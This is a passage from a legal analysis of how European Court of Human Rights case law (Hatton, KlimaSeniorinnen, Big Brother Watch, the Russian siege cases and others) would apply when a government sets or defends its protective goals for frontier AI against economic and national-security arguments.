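A government that has to justify its protective goal for frontier AI will probably cite the technology's potential benefits for medicine, science and the economy. It is entitled to take those benefits into account. The question is whether they allow it to choose a weaker goal, or only to reach the same goal more slowly and cheaply. The best place to start is the Heathrow case, *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), in which two panels of judges at the European Court of Human Rights considered much the same evidence and reached opposite results.

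### Night flights at Heathrow

In 1993 the British government changed its rules on night flights. It gave each type of aircraft a noise score, from 0.5 points for the quietest to 16 for the loudest, and gave each of London's three main airports a quota of points to use between 11.30 p.m. and 6 a.m. Airlines could fly a few loud planes or many quiet ones. Eight people living near Heathrow complained that the noise had become worse. One of them, Ruth Hatton, said that aircraft woke her at around 4 a.m. unless she wore ear plugs. Her doctor prescribed antidepressants, and in 1997 her family moved away.

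The government had commissioned a study of 400 people living near airports. It found that a loud aircraft had about a 1 in 75 chance of waking the average person, although 2 to 3% of people were much more sensitive. The study did not cover people who could not get to sleep, or get back to sleep after waking.

The evidence on benefits was thinner. Airlines told the government that a typical daily night flight brought in £70–175 million a year. A later report, commissioned by the airlines' trade association, valued one extra daily long-haul night flight at £20–30 million a year, and airline profits made up more than half of that. The government admitted in 1998 that it could not test the association's figures and had not tried to value night flights itself, because reliable and impartial data were hard to get.

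In October 2001 a Chamber found a violation of Article 8 by five votes to two. It held that a mere reference to the country's economic well-being could not outweigh people's rights in environmental matters. In its view, the government should have critically examined how much night flights contributed to the economy and looked for the solution that burdened residents least. The government asked the Grand Chamber to rehear the case, complaining that this test reduced its margin of appreciation "to vanishing-point".

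The Grand Chamber agreed with the government in July 2003, by twelve votes to five. It gave Britain a wide margin because the scheme was a matter of general policy, and because disturbing people's sleep was a less intimate intrusion than, for example, regulating their sex lives through criminal law. It also noted that the amended scheme was lawful under British law. In *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994), by contrast, the Court had found that a town's economic interests did not justify the fumes and noise from a waste-treatment plant, but that plant had been operating without a licence.

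The Grand Chamber required very little evidence of the benefits. It said it was "reasonable to assume" that night flights contributed at least something to the economy, and it inferred from the government's reports that these flights were linked to flight connections in general. It accepted that the airlines' interests were hard to separate from the country's. The five dissenting judges objected that the government had taken its economic claims from the aviation industry and had not shown how much the economy would suffer if it halved or stopped the flights.

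However, the European Court of Human Rights did not decide the case on the economic argument alone. The Grand Chamber noted that the final scheme was stricter than the government's first proposal, that ministers had refused the industry's requests for a shorter restricted period, and that each scheme ran for at most five years before a review. It also considered it important that the most sensitive residents could sell their houses without a loss and move elsewhere.

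A government could rely on *Hatton* to argue that it needs no precise estimate of AI's benefits before it takes them into account. But several of the facts that helped Britain would be missing. Nobody can move away from an AI catastrophe, and a government cannot correct one at the next five-year review. *Hatton* also concerned Article 8, which expressly allows states to restrict private life in the interests of "the economic well-being of the country", whereas Article 2, which protects the right to life, does not mention the economy. Under Article 2, a government could still use the rule against disproportionate burdens to argue that a particular safeguard is too expensive, but it would be harder to argue from that rule that a profitable industry justifies a higher risk of mass death.

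### Would AI safety carry "considerable weight"?

In *Hatton*, a case about night flights at Heathrow, the Grand Chamber refused to give environmental rights special status when weighing them against economic interests. Twenty-one years later, in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it gave climate protection "considerable weight" in any such balance. It did not overrule *Hatton*, so a government defending its AI policy would argue that its case resembles *Hatton*, while a claimant would argue that it is closer to *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

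A court could more easily give AI safety considerable weight than reduce a state's margin of appreciation. The reduced margin depends partly on targets that states have accepted, but the European Court of Human Rights did not cite an agreed target among its reasons for giving considerable weight. A court could therefore tell a government to take AI safety very seriously without setting the level of safety it must reach.

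The scientific evidence is again the weak point. It is stronger for biological weapons than for loss of control, so judges might give considerable weight to preventing the first and less to preventing the second. Even considerable weight might not outweigh the competing interests.

### Why the benefits might widen the margin

The government would argue that it should have a wide margin in setting the goal because the benefits of AI may be very large and may save lives, and because nothing else can provide them.

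Even supporters of strict regulation accept that the benefits may be large. Druzin and colleagues expect AI to produce an "explosion of innovation" and transform society more than any earlier technology. A government could argue that few decisions are better suited to an elected parliament than whether to hold back such a technology.

The claim about lives matters more legally, because it puts the right to life on both sides of the case. Suppose a future model would help scientists find a cancer treatment a year sooner. If the state delays the model by a year, people the treatment could have saved will die. The state would then be choosing between two dangers to life, with no cautious option that avoids both. As in *Evans*, the need to balance competing interests would support a wider margin.

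This argument depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a stricter goal would delay a medical advance by a year and so cause 100,000 deaths. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the stricter goal prevents more deaths than it causes, on average, as long as it reduces the probability of the catastrophe by more than 1 in 80,000. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the goal has to reduce the probability by more than 1 in 10. The government therefore has a much stronger case against the stricter goal when the danger is a limited attack than when it is extinction. But a court could not decide the case on this basis, because nobody knows how many deaths the delay would cause or how much the goal would reduce the probability.

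A claimant would say that AI's risks and benefits are not legally equal. The right to life obliges a state to protect people from dangers it knows about, and a duty to permit a technology that might one day produce a cure does not easily follow from that. But the government only has to show that the lives AI might save are a legitimate reason for its decision, which seems undeniable.

The balance also differs from the one at Heathrow because the government there was choosing between two groups, passengers who gained from night flights and residents who lost sleep. Human extinction would kill everyone, including the patients whom AI had cured. A person with a terminal illness might still reasonably accept the risk of extinction, since waiting is also likely to kill them, but they would be accepting it for other people too.

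The last part of the argument is that AI has no ready substitute. A country that gives up coal can get electricity from wind, sunlight or nuclear power, so the Court could require Switzerland to aim for net zero without asking the Swiss to give up energy. But if a government forbids a new AI model, there may be no other technology that can do the same work.

This difference is real, but it is easy to exaggerate. The European Court of Human Rights recognised in KlimaSeniorinnen that cutting emissions would require a profound transformation of many parts of the economy, so the substitutes for fossil fuels were neither complete nor cheap. AI also has partial substitutes, including older models, specialised systems and human researchers. The most important substitute for a dangerous model is a safer version of the same model. A limit on catastrophic risk rules out the benefits only if developers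 cannot provide them within that limit.

### What the claimant would reply

The government is likely to defend the next model by describing what current models do. A claimant would answer that people already have those benefits and would keep them if the state delayed the next model. The relevant benefit is what the new model would add. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is one of the best-known scientific successes of AI, and two of its developers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. But it is a specialised system, so its success is poor evidence that a state must tolerate more risk from a general-purpose model.

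Both sides could rely on *Hatton*. The airlines' trade association tried to estimate the value of one additional flight, which is the right kind of figure. But the Grand Chamber was willing to infer the value of night flights from their link with aviation in general. A government could similarly ask the judges to infer the value of the next model from its link with AI in general. This might succeed if they allowed a wide margin of appreciation, but they would probably want more specific evidence if they gave considerable weight to safety.

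The claimant could also accept that the benefits are real and argue that they should affect the means or the timing. A state could let hospitals use a model before the general public, pay for safety tests so that they finish sooner, or review a restriction after six months. These measures would bring the benefits forward without allowing a greater risk of catastrophe. This argument fails if no available safeguard makes the model safe enough. The state then has to give up the benefit, at least for a time, or accept more risk, and it cannot describe that decision as a choice of means.

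Finally, a claimant would argue that a disputed benefit is a weak reason to accept an irreversible harm. A government that is too cautious can usually change its mind and receive most of the benefit later, while one that is too relaxed may have no chance to correct its mistake. The government would respond that the harm is also disputed, and that a delay is irreversible for anyone who dies during it. Both points are fair, and they make the claimant's argument much stronger against commercial benefits, which people can generally enjoy a year late, than against medical ones.

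### What the coding studies found

Software development is a good place to look for AI's economic benefits because programmers adopted AI tools early and leave detailed records of their work. The results show that the benefit can be much smaller for a finished product than for a single task.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They covered three generations of AI tools: autocomplete that suggests code as a person types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI without the researchers knowing.

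With all three kinds of tool, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to a program) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases (finished versions for people to use). The gap between coding activity and releases was even wider for the agents that work alongside a developer, which increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

Comparing 180% with 30% somewhat overstates the gap between commits and releases. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. Without them, commits increased by about 140%, which is still far more than the 30% increase in releases.

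Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, test it and decide whether to publish it, and AI has not sped up that work nearly as much. The researchers also examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any marketplace.

A government could fairly point to the study's limits. The researchers could not measure software quality directly, and the marketplaces do not cover programs that companies build for their own use. Developers also chose whether to adopt the tools, so adopters may have differed from other developers in ways that the matching missed. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive, but also other studies that found gains of 35–40%.

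A different method produced a much smaller figure. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to over 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI writes 29% of the functions (small units of a program) that American developers produce in Python. The summary of their published data gives the resulting increase in quarterly code contributions as 3.6%. This is not directly comparable with the 180%, which measures what happened to people who adopted particular tools, but in court the government could cite one figure and the claimant the other, both from serious research.

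A government should not assume that the public gains as much as a task speeds up, though AI's benefits may still be large. The same problem could arise in medicine, where a model that suggests a thousand possible drugs saves nobody until laboratories and clinical trials have shown that one of them works. Future models may remove some of these bottlenecks, in which case these studies would underestimate their benefits.

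### Four questions for a court or an official

Suppose a parliament is considering a law that bans companies from releasing any model that gives meaningful help with making a biological weapon. A developer objects that the law would delay its next model by nine months. It says its current models have made programmers far more productive and the next one will help discover drugs. An official could test this objection with four questions. They leave aside any military advantage, which belongs under national security.

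1. **Which benefit?** The official should look for the result that people actually care about, such as useful software or patients who recover. If she writes down 180% when releases rose by 30%, she makes the cost of delay look six times as large. She could also make the opposite mistake. If she counts only downloads from app stores, she will miss any software that a hospital has built for itself.

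2. **Who receives it?** Some of the value will go to patients and customers, and some to the developer's shareholders. In the Heathrow figures, over half the value of an extra flight was airline profit. An official who treats all of a company's revenue as a public benefit will let the company's finances set the level of protection for everyone. Ignoring profits completely would also be wrong, since they pay wages and taxes, and the Grand Chamber accepted that an industry's interests overlap with the country's.

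3. **Compared with what?** The alternative to releasing the model now is a world in which people keep using existing models and receive a safer version of the new one nine months later. If the official compares the release with a world without AI, she will count every benefit of the technology as a cost of the law, and almost any restriction will look ruinous. If she assumes that existing models can do everything the new one could, the delay will seem to cost nothing, and she will have no reason to keep it short.

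4. **Does the benefit bear on the goal or the means?** The official should ask whether the developer could provide the benefit and still comply with the limit. If it could, perhaps by removing the dangerous capability or giving access only to approved laboratories, the benefit is a reason to help it do so quickly. Weakening the limit would expose everyone to more risk merely to save the company time. If no version of the model can comply, the benefit does bear on the goal, and parliament has to decide openly whether drug discovery is worth the additional danger. A minister who avoids that decision by granting exemptions will leave the limit in the statute book while the real level of protection falls.

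## Step four: weigh national security

A government may also defend a weak protective goal on national security grounds, arguing that its armed forces and intelligence agencies need the best models available, or that it cannot explain its decision without revealing secrets. The European Court of Human Rights usually gives states a wide margin of appreciation when they rely on national security. But the leading cases on that margin concern secret files and surveillance, where people complained that the state had interfered with their rights. Someone who challenges a weak goal for AI is complaining instead that the state does too little to protect people.

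### Secret files and mass surveillance

Torsten Leander, a Swedish carpenter, lost a temporary job at a naval museum after a security check. The police had given the military authorities information about him from a secret register, and he was never allowed to see or answer it. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), he complained under Article 8 that Sweden had no reason to treat him as a risk and that its rules were not clear enough to count as law. He did not dispute that Sweden needed to vet people for sensitive posts.

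The Court found no violation of Article 8. It said Sweden's margin was "a wide one" in assessing whether there was a pressing social need for the interference, "and in particular in choosing the means" of protecting national security. It also warned that secret surveillance could destroy democracy on the ground of defending it, so it required adequate and effective guarantees against abuse. Sweden had several such guarantees. For example, members of parliament, including some from the opposition, sat on the police board that released the files, and any one of them could veto a release. Only the government could then approve it.

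Thirty-four years later, in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Grand Chamber distinguished a state's decision to have a surveillance system from the way the state runs it. The case concerned bulk interception, in which intelligence agencies collect huge numbers of messages as they cross borders and then search them. In paragraph 347 the Court said that states have a wide margin in "deciding what type of interception regime is necessary" to protect national security against serious external threats, but that their margin in operating the system "must be narrower".

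The Court allowed the wide margin because terrorists, criminal networks and hostile states use sophisticated technology to avoid detection. It narrowed the margin for operating an interception system because agencies could easily abuse it. Agencies must therefore assess at each stage whether their actions are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government must authorise the interception at the outset, and independent supervisors must check it while it is under way and afterwards. Britain lost partly because a minister had authorised the interception instead of an independent body.

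### Is this the reverse of the climate case?

In the Swiss climate case, the Court gave states little freedom over their aims and much more over the means, including operational choices. *Big Brother Watch* seems to do the reverse, because a state may largely decide for itself whether it needs a surveillance system, but the Court closely reviews how the state runs it. A government could therefore argue that once AI becomes a matter of national security, ministers set the goal and judges may examine only the details.

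The reversal is real for operational choices, which the Court put within the wide margin in the climate case and within the narrower one in the surveillance case. It is much less complete for goals, because bulk interception is itself a means. The goal was national security, and in paragraph 338 the Court described the wide margin as one in "choosing how best to achieve" it. The Court was not asked how much security Britain should aim for, so although the judgment shows that a state has considerable freedom to adopt a powerful tool for protecting its people, it does not show that a state may choose to protect them less.

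The two judgments differ mainly because one concerned a danger from state action and the other a danger from inaction. The Court looked most closely at how the intelligence agency used its powers, since that use is what threatens privacy. Switzerland endangered its residents' health by doing too little, so in that case the Court concentrated on what the state had committed itself to do.

Frontier AI could lead to complaints about the state's own surveillance and about its failure to regulate companies. If an intelligence service used a model to search through private messages, or officials secretly inspected a developer's systems, the people affected could rely on *Big Brother Watch*. The government would have a wide margin in deciding that it needed the power and a narrower one in using it. But close review of state operations would do little for a person who complains that the government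 lets companies release dangerous models, because she is not challenging anything the state operates. Cases in which people had died and the state relied on national security are a better guide to her complaint than the surveillance cases.

### What Article 15 allows

Article 15 of the Convention lets a state derogate from (temporarily suspend) some of its duties in war or another public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. A state may derogate from Article 8, on which the Court based the reduced margin in the climate case. It may not derogate from Article 2, the right to life, except for deaths resulting from lawful acts of war.

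That exception might cover soldiers whom an army lawfully kills with AI-guided weapons. It would not cover civilians who die because a company released an unsafe model, even if the country was at war at the time. A claimant who fears that a government will declare an emergency therefore has good reason to rely on Article 2 as well as Article 8.

Article 15 does not settle how much the state must do under Article 2. The duty to protect life already takes account of feasibility and cost. Instead of derogating, a government would probably argue that, given the needs of national defence, it had done everything Article 2 could reasonably require.

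### Two sieges in Russia

In October 2002, heavily armed Chechen separatists took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. After about two days of talks, the security forces filled the building with a gas that made most of the hostage-takers unconscious, then stormed it. More than 120 hostages died. Survivors and relatives brought *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), in which the European Court of Human Rights reviewed some parts of the operation much more strictly than others.

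The court accepted the decisions to storm the theatre and to use the gas. Because the authorities had faced "difficult and agonising decisions", it allowed them a margin of appreciation on the military and technical aspects, even though some of their choices looked doubtful in hindsight. It also said that it was in no position to tell states whether to negotiate with terrorists.

The Court was stricter about the rescue. The authorities had had about two days to prepare, they controlled the area outside the building, and they should have had a general emergency plan. "The more predictable a hazard, the greater the obligation to protect against it," the Court said. Yet nobody had told the doctors to expect gas, and the hospitals had brought in mostly surgeons when they needed toxicologists. The mass evacuation began at least 80 minutes after the gas entered the hall. One hospital received 213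 victims within half an hour. The Court found that Russia had breached its duty to protect life.

The judgment is also useful on secrecy. The Court assumed that the security service had kept the gas secret for fear of a leak, and it did not criticise the service for keeping it from the doctors while preparing the attack. But the Court could not see why nobody told them shortly before the gas was used, or at least straight afterwards. The security service had a good reason for secrecy only while a leak could still ruin the operation.

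In September 2004 more than thirty attackers seized a school in Beslan, in the North Caucasus, where over 1,000 people were attending a ceremony for the new school year. Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog on the Court's case law, reports that 331 people died, including 186 children. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017) the Court held unanimously that Russia had failed to prevent the attack. By five votes to two, it also faulted the planning of the rescue and the use of weapons such as flame-throwers and a tank gun while hostages may still have been inside.

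The authorities knew at least several days in advance that an armed group near the regional border was planning to attack a school or similar place on 1 September. The attackers still drove at least 35 kilometres to Beslan and met only one police officer on the way, whom they disarmed. The only officer guarding the ceremony had no gun, radio or mobile phone.

In *Tagayeva*, the Court said that political choices in the fight against terrorism are by nature outside its supervision. It treated the choice between guarding possible targets and trying to disrupt the plot as a question of tactics. A government could argue that the level of protection against AI is the same kind of political choice.

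But the Court also said that whichever tactics Russia chose had to be ones that could reasonably be expected to prevent or minimise the known risk. Russia could choose its strategy, but protecting the schoolchildren was not optional. The Court gave quite specific examples of political choices, such as whether to negotiate and how to divide responsibility between officials, and did not include how safe the public should be among them.

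The table sets these cases beside the climate case.

| Case | Where the state had more freedom | Where the Court looked more closely |
|---|---|---|
| KlimaSeniorinnen | The choice of climate measures | Whether the state had adequate aims |
| *Leander* | The need for staff vetting, and how to do it | Guarantees against abuse |
| *Big Brother Watch* | The type of interception system | How the agencies ran it |
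| *Finogenov* | Storming the theatre and using gas | The rescue and medical care |
| *Tagayeva* | Political choices and tactics | Prevention, planning and the use of force |

### How specific must the warning be?

The two sieges also show how much a government has to know before it must act. In the Moscow case the Court rejected the complaint that Russia should have prevented the attack, because there was no evidence that the authorities had specific information about it. Before the Beslan attack the authorities knew the area, the kind of target and the date, though not which school. The Court thought this was enough to show a real and immediate risk to the people who would be there.

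Most warnings about catastrophic AI risk are closer to Moscow than to Beslan, since they describe a kind of harm without a place or date. If an intelligence agency learned that a particular group was using a model to make a pathogen, the government would have to take reasonable steps to stop it. A report that future models might help such a group would not create that duty, but it would still be relevant to the state's general duty to regulate dangerous activities, which does not depend on advance notice of a particular attack.

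A claimant could point out that the Court also recognised, in *Tagayeva*, a duty to give general protection to society. This helps the claimant, but the earlier judgments the Court cited for this duty concerned violent prisoners whom the state had released, and the authorities in those cases knew exactly who might be dangerous.

Governments also have less excuse for bad planning on AI than Russia had during the sieges. The Court has relaxed its standard where a matter lay far beyond its expertise and the authorities were under tremendous time pressure and had little control over events. A parliament setting a goal for AI may be dealing with a matter beyond the judges' expertise, but it has months or years and controls its own legislation. If a model were already disrupting hospital computers, ministers deciding whether to shut down a network could expect the kind of deference Russia received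 for storming the theatre. The judges would still ask whether anyone had prepared for such an attack.

### People exposed in secret military tests

Britain tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific and Australia between 1952 and 1967, and more than 20,000 servicemen took part. At Christmas Island, officers ordered men to line up in the open and face away from each explosion with their eyes covered. The European Court of Human Rights decided two cases about these tests on 9 June 1998.

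The applicant in *L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom* (1998) was the daughter of a catering assistant who had been on the island for four of the explosions. She was diagnosed with leukaemia at about four. She argued that the state should have warned her parents so that doctors could have found the disease earlier. The Court asked whether the state had done all that it could have been required to do to keep her life from being "avoidably put at risk". It held that the authorities would have had to warn the family without being asked only if it had appeared likely at the time that her father's exposure created a real risk to her health. They had no such indication, so the Court found no violation of Article 2.

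In *L.C.B.*, the Court applied the duty to protect life to the consequences of a secret weapons programme, but the applicant lost because the danger was too uncertain. Records from the time suggested that radiation on the island had stayed below dangerous levels, and scientists disagreed about whether a father's exposure could cause leukaemia in his child. A government would cite the case against anyone who claimed it should have warned the public about a speculative AI risk. The claimant would answer that the Court now expects more. In the Naples waste case of 2025, it required Italy to investigate credible warnings even though the waste's exact effects on health were unproven.

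The second case was *McGinley and Egan v. the United Kingdom* (1998), brought by two servicemen who wanted to know how much radiation they had received. The Court held that Article 8 requires a government engaging in hazardous activities that might have hidden effects on the health of those involved to give them an "effective and accessible procedure" for seeking all relevant and appropriate information. The men lost, by five votes to four, because they had not used a procedure for requesting documents from the pensions tribunal.

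The ruling does not show how the Court would handle a genuine claim of secrecy. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the Court did, had thought that the government would refuse to release the radiation records on security grounds. But the government told the Court that it had no pressing security reason to withhold them, so the judges had no security claim to weigh against the men's interest in the information.

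Thomas Roche, a former soldier, had more success. He had taken part in gas tests at Porton Down, the British chemical weapons research centre, and had spent years trying to find out how the tests had affected him. In *Roche v. the United Kingdom* (2005) the Grand Chamber unanimously found a violation of Article 8. Officials had released documents piecemeal, and the judges thought someone who had persistently asked for such information should not have to go to court to get it.

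These cases would apply most directly if a defence ministry tested a dangerous AI system on or near its own personnel. They are less helpful to the general public, because the duty in *McGinley and Egan* covers people involved in the state's own hazardous activity. *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), about a chemical factory near Manfredonia, is a closer precedent for a private model. The Court distinguished the two cases by explaining that the factory's risk to residents was undisputed and that the authorities held information that would have helped residents assess the danger. If a government laboratory found that a widely used model could cause serious harm and kept the result secret, the people at risk could rely on *Guerra*, but they would have to show that the danger to them was comparably clear.

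### The security exemptions in the two AI instruments

The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI both exempt some security activities, but they define the exemptions differently.

Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. It also does not apply to AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", or to systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes. These exclusions apply whichever kind of organisation carries out the work, so a private contractor can benefit from them as well as a ministry.

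The most important word is "exclusively". Under the Act's preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes remains within the Act, and the Act also applies to any later civilian use of a military system. The exemptions for particular uses also refer to AI systems, whereas the duties on catastrophic risk fall on companies that provide general-purpose models. A developer that sells a model to the public would therefore struggle to avoid those duties on the ground that the army also uses it.

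Article 3 of the Framework Convention contains a looser exemption. A state need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", a much wider phrase than "exclusively". But it must conduct those activities consistently with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions. A separate paragraph excludes national defence altogether, without that condition. A third, which is not about security, excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it might not cover a test from which a model could escape.

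Neither exemption removes a state's duties under the European Convention on Human Rights, because an exemption limits only the law that contains it, and the Convention has no general exemption for defence or national security. The AI Act leaves national security to the member states, which are bound by the Convention. Article 21 of the Framework Convention also preserves the rights and obligations that states have under other human rights treaties.

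The exemptions could still help a government argue that there is no European consensus. States negotiated two major AI instruments within a few years and kept national security largely out of both. A court could reasonably infer that they share no standard for military AI and so allow them a wider margin there. That inference would be harder to draw for commercial models, which the AI Act covers in detail.

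### Does security justify a weaker goal for AI?

Suppose a parliament is considering a limit that would stop companies from training models with advanced hacking abilities. The defence ministry objects that it needs such models to find weaknesses in the country's networks before an enemy does. This objection is serious because the Court recognised cyberattacks as a grave threat to national security in *Big Brother Watch*, and in *Leander* it gave Sweden a wide margin in assessing what its security required. Better defences could also save lives, so the government could argue that rejecting the limit protects the right to life.

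The main weakness of this argument is that companies build most frontier models for commercial customers. The ministry's need for a model is not a reason to let the public use it. Parliament could ban public release of the hacking abilities and let the ministry use them under secure conditions. The government might respond that the armed forces buy from the same companies that sell to the public, and that these companies may not build a model they can sell only to the state. That reply has some force against a ban on training, but much less against a duty to remove dangerous abilities from the public version.

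A court would also want evidence that the security need was real. According to the Council of Europe's *National Security and European Case-Law*, a report by the Court's research division, states have some discretion, and even a large measure of it, in evaluating threats and deciding how to combat them. But the Court now tends to require national bodies to verify that an alleged threat "has a reasonable basis in fact", and the margin it allows in security cases "is no longer uniformly broad".

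The government may say that it cannot produce the evidence because it is classified. This will sometimes be true, and the Court accepts that intelligence agencies have a legitimate need for secrecy. In *Big Brother Watch*, though, the Court treated secrecy as a reason for more independent supervision, because the public could not check the system for itself. A judge in an AI case could similarly expect an independent body with access to the secret material to examine the ministry's claim. The claim would deserve less weight if nobody outside the ministry had examined it. Withholding crucial documents from the Court is also risky. In *Finogenov* the Court repeated that it can draw strong inferences against a state that holds the evidence about a death and does not disclose it.

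Governments also describe frontier AI as a security threat. The supporters of the Paris Call of November 2026 presented their planned evaluations of frontier models as a matter of "AI safety and security". In September, the United States and China apparently agreed on an incident channel, which suggests that even the states with the most to gain from AI think it could create danger between them.

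A European government that supports such statements cannot easily cite security as a reason for a weak goal. If it believes that terrorists could use a model to make a biological weapon, its security policy is a reason to restrict the model. The Court has also treated growing threats as a reason to let states do more to protect people, as in its bulk interception cases. A government's knowledge of a threat can also increase its duty to act, as in the Beslan case.

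The government could answer that a technology can be both dangerous and essential to defence, as nuclear technology is. But countries with nuclear weapons still set strict safety rules for civilian reactors, including limits on public radiation exposure that operators cannot choose for themselves. They protect military secrets through separate arrangements.

National security gives a state a good argument for treating military AI separately, and perhaps for keeping part of its reasoning secret. It gives a much weaker argument for lowering the level of protection from models sold to the public. Ministers who want to lower it should have to identify the defence capability that the state would lose under a stricter goal and explain why the armed forces could not keep it under an exemption.

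## Step five: review the means the state has chosen

A claimant may accept a state's protective goal but complain that the state's laws and policies will not achieve it. In climate cases, the European Court of Human Rights gives states more freedom in choosing means than in setting goals. If the Court applied the same distinction to AI, the state would try to classify a disputed measure as a means, while the claimant would try to classify it as a goal.

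In *Greenpeace Nordic*, the Court treated Norway's oil exploration licences as a matter of means. Heri and Jamali (2025) object in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* that this disconnected real projects from climate targets. A state that keeps opening oil fields may make its own target impossible to meet.

### Which AI measures are goals?

No known judgment gives a test for telling a goal from a means. A workable test is whether the state could drop the measure and still give people the same protection in another way. If it could, the measure is a means. Licences, compute thresholds, audits, liability rules and most pauses are means by that test, although a good lawyer could present several of them as goals.

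A licence requirement bars companies from training or releasing a frontier model without official permission. The government would say that it could supervise companies in other ways, such as by requiring them to notify a regulator that can intervene. A claimant would answer that licensing is hardly optional for a dangerous activity, since the Court in *Öneryıldız* listed it among the matters that the rules must govern. She could also point to the licence conditions. A condition that rules out meaningful help with a biological weapon works as a red line, so a minister who relaxes it changes the goal.

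A training-compute threshold applies extra rules to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The EU's AI Act, in its original 2024 text, sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The threshold is only weakly comparable to a Swiss emissions target, though a claimant would compare the two to argue that a parliament lowers the public's protection when it raises the threshold. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, whereas computation harms nobody by itself and is only a rough guide to what a model can do. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation, the state may have to lower the threshold just to maintain the same protection.

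The government might do the opposite and present the threshold as its goal, for example by announcing that inspectors will test every model above it by 2028. That target sets the amount of testing but not how safe a model has to be.

A pause on training is harder to classify as a goal or a means. A six-month pause is a means, because it ends on a fixed date whether or not safety has improved. But a pause that lasts until developers show that they can reliably shut a model down sets a safety standard. A claimant would present that standard as the goal and the pause as the consequence of failing to meet it. The government would reply that any pause resembles the ban on fossil fuel sales in *Fliegenschnee*, which the Court treated as one possible measure among many.

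Mandatory outside audits are a means, since a state could send its own inspectors instead. Classifying them as a means helps the government less than it does elsewhere, because in environmental cases the Court gives procedural safeguards particular importance when it decides whether a state has kept within its margin. A claimant would therefore call the audit a safeguard and ask for close review.

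Liability rules make a developer pay for harm that its model causes. A government would call them a means of deterring carelessness that leaves the precautions to the people who know the model best. A cap on damages limits only what the company pays. A claimant might attack the cap as a disguised acceptable-risk level, because it fixes how much harm a company can do at other people's expense, but that goes too far. Her simpler objection to a state that relies on liability alone is that no company could pay for a million deaths, and no one could sue after an extinction.

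### Can a claimant demand a pause?

A wide margin in choosing means implies that nobody has a right to a particular measure. If several measures could be adequate, a claimant proves little by showing that the state rejected the one she prefers. She has to show that the state's measures, taken together, are inadequate.

Suppose a French claimant asks for a two-year pause on training models more capable than today's. The government replies that it tests models before release, restricts access to their dangerous abilities and inspects laboratory security. Unless she shows that this combination is inadequate, the Court need not decide whether a pause would work better. She would also have to show that a French pause had a real prospect of reducing the harm, which is difficult if companies in California and China carry on training. Even if she won, the Court would normally leave France to choose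 the remedy, as it did with Switzerland.

To get around the margin, she argues that only a pause can reach the goal. A state is free to choose between measures that work, so if only one works, the duty to reach the goal becomes a duty to adopt that measure. No court is known to have stated this as a rule. *Öneryıldız* offers some support, because the Court named the gas-extraction system that Istanbul should have installed at the tip. *Greenpeace Nordic* offers more on procedure, because the Court told states exactly which emissions an assessment has to count, even though it restated the wide margin.

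To make this argument, the claimant must show that the goal binds the state, that the alternatives would fail, that the pause would succeed, and that the state can reasonably bear the burden. Suppose parliament bans training any model that its developer cannot reliably shut down. If the government's own testers then report that no developer can show it could reliably shut down the next generation of models, the only way to obey the law is not to train them. If parliament has promised only to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, the argument will probably fail, because a government can nearly always name another precaution to try first.

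A lawyer could abuse this exception by defining the goal so narrowly that only her preferred measure would achieve it. For example, only a pause could achieve the goal of "no more capable models before 2030", because the pause is part of the goal. A court should therefore take the goal from the state's own law. The government could still avoid the measure by amending that law, since it probably has a wide margin in setting the level of protection from AI, but it would have to tell voters that it was accepting more risk.

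### What the Court can still review

Even when a state is free to choose its means, judges can check whether it has adopted binding rules in time and whether officials apply them. In paragraph 314 of *Greenpeace Nordic*, the European Court of Human Rights described the state's primary duty as adopting rules and applying them effectively in practice, because Convention rights must be "practical and effective, not theoretical and illusory". In his Verfassungsblog article, Judge Pavli likewise says that even the best plans achieve little without effective measures to implement them.

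Voluntary commitments, such as those that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, do badly on the second of these checks. The Court did not accept Switzerland's promise to other states as a substitute for binding national law, and a company's promise gives the public even less, because the state itself has undertaken nothing. *Öneryıldız* also requires compulsory rules for dangerous activities. The Court has never decided whether frontier AI is such an activity, but if it is, a purely voluntary regime would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

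A government would defend voluntary commitments as quick to make and easy to update, and it might add that companies share more with officials who cannot fine them. These are reasonable grounds for starting with a voluntary regime, but they become less persuasive over time, or once a company has broken a commitment without consequence. The government's defence would be much stronger if a regulator already had the legal power to intervene when a company broke a commitment.

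A binding rule can also be too easy to avoid. Norwegian law requires an impact assessment before a company extracts oil, but the ministry could waive the requirement case by case. The Court agreed with the environmental groups that widespread waivers could "completely undermine" the purpose of the assessment. A claimant could make the same argument against an AI law that requires a company to follow its own safety framework but lets the company rewrite the framework whenever a new model would not meet it.

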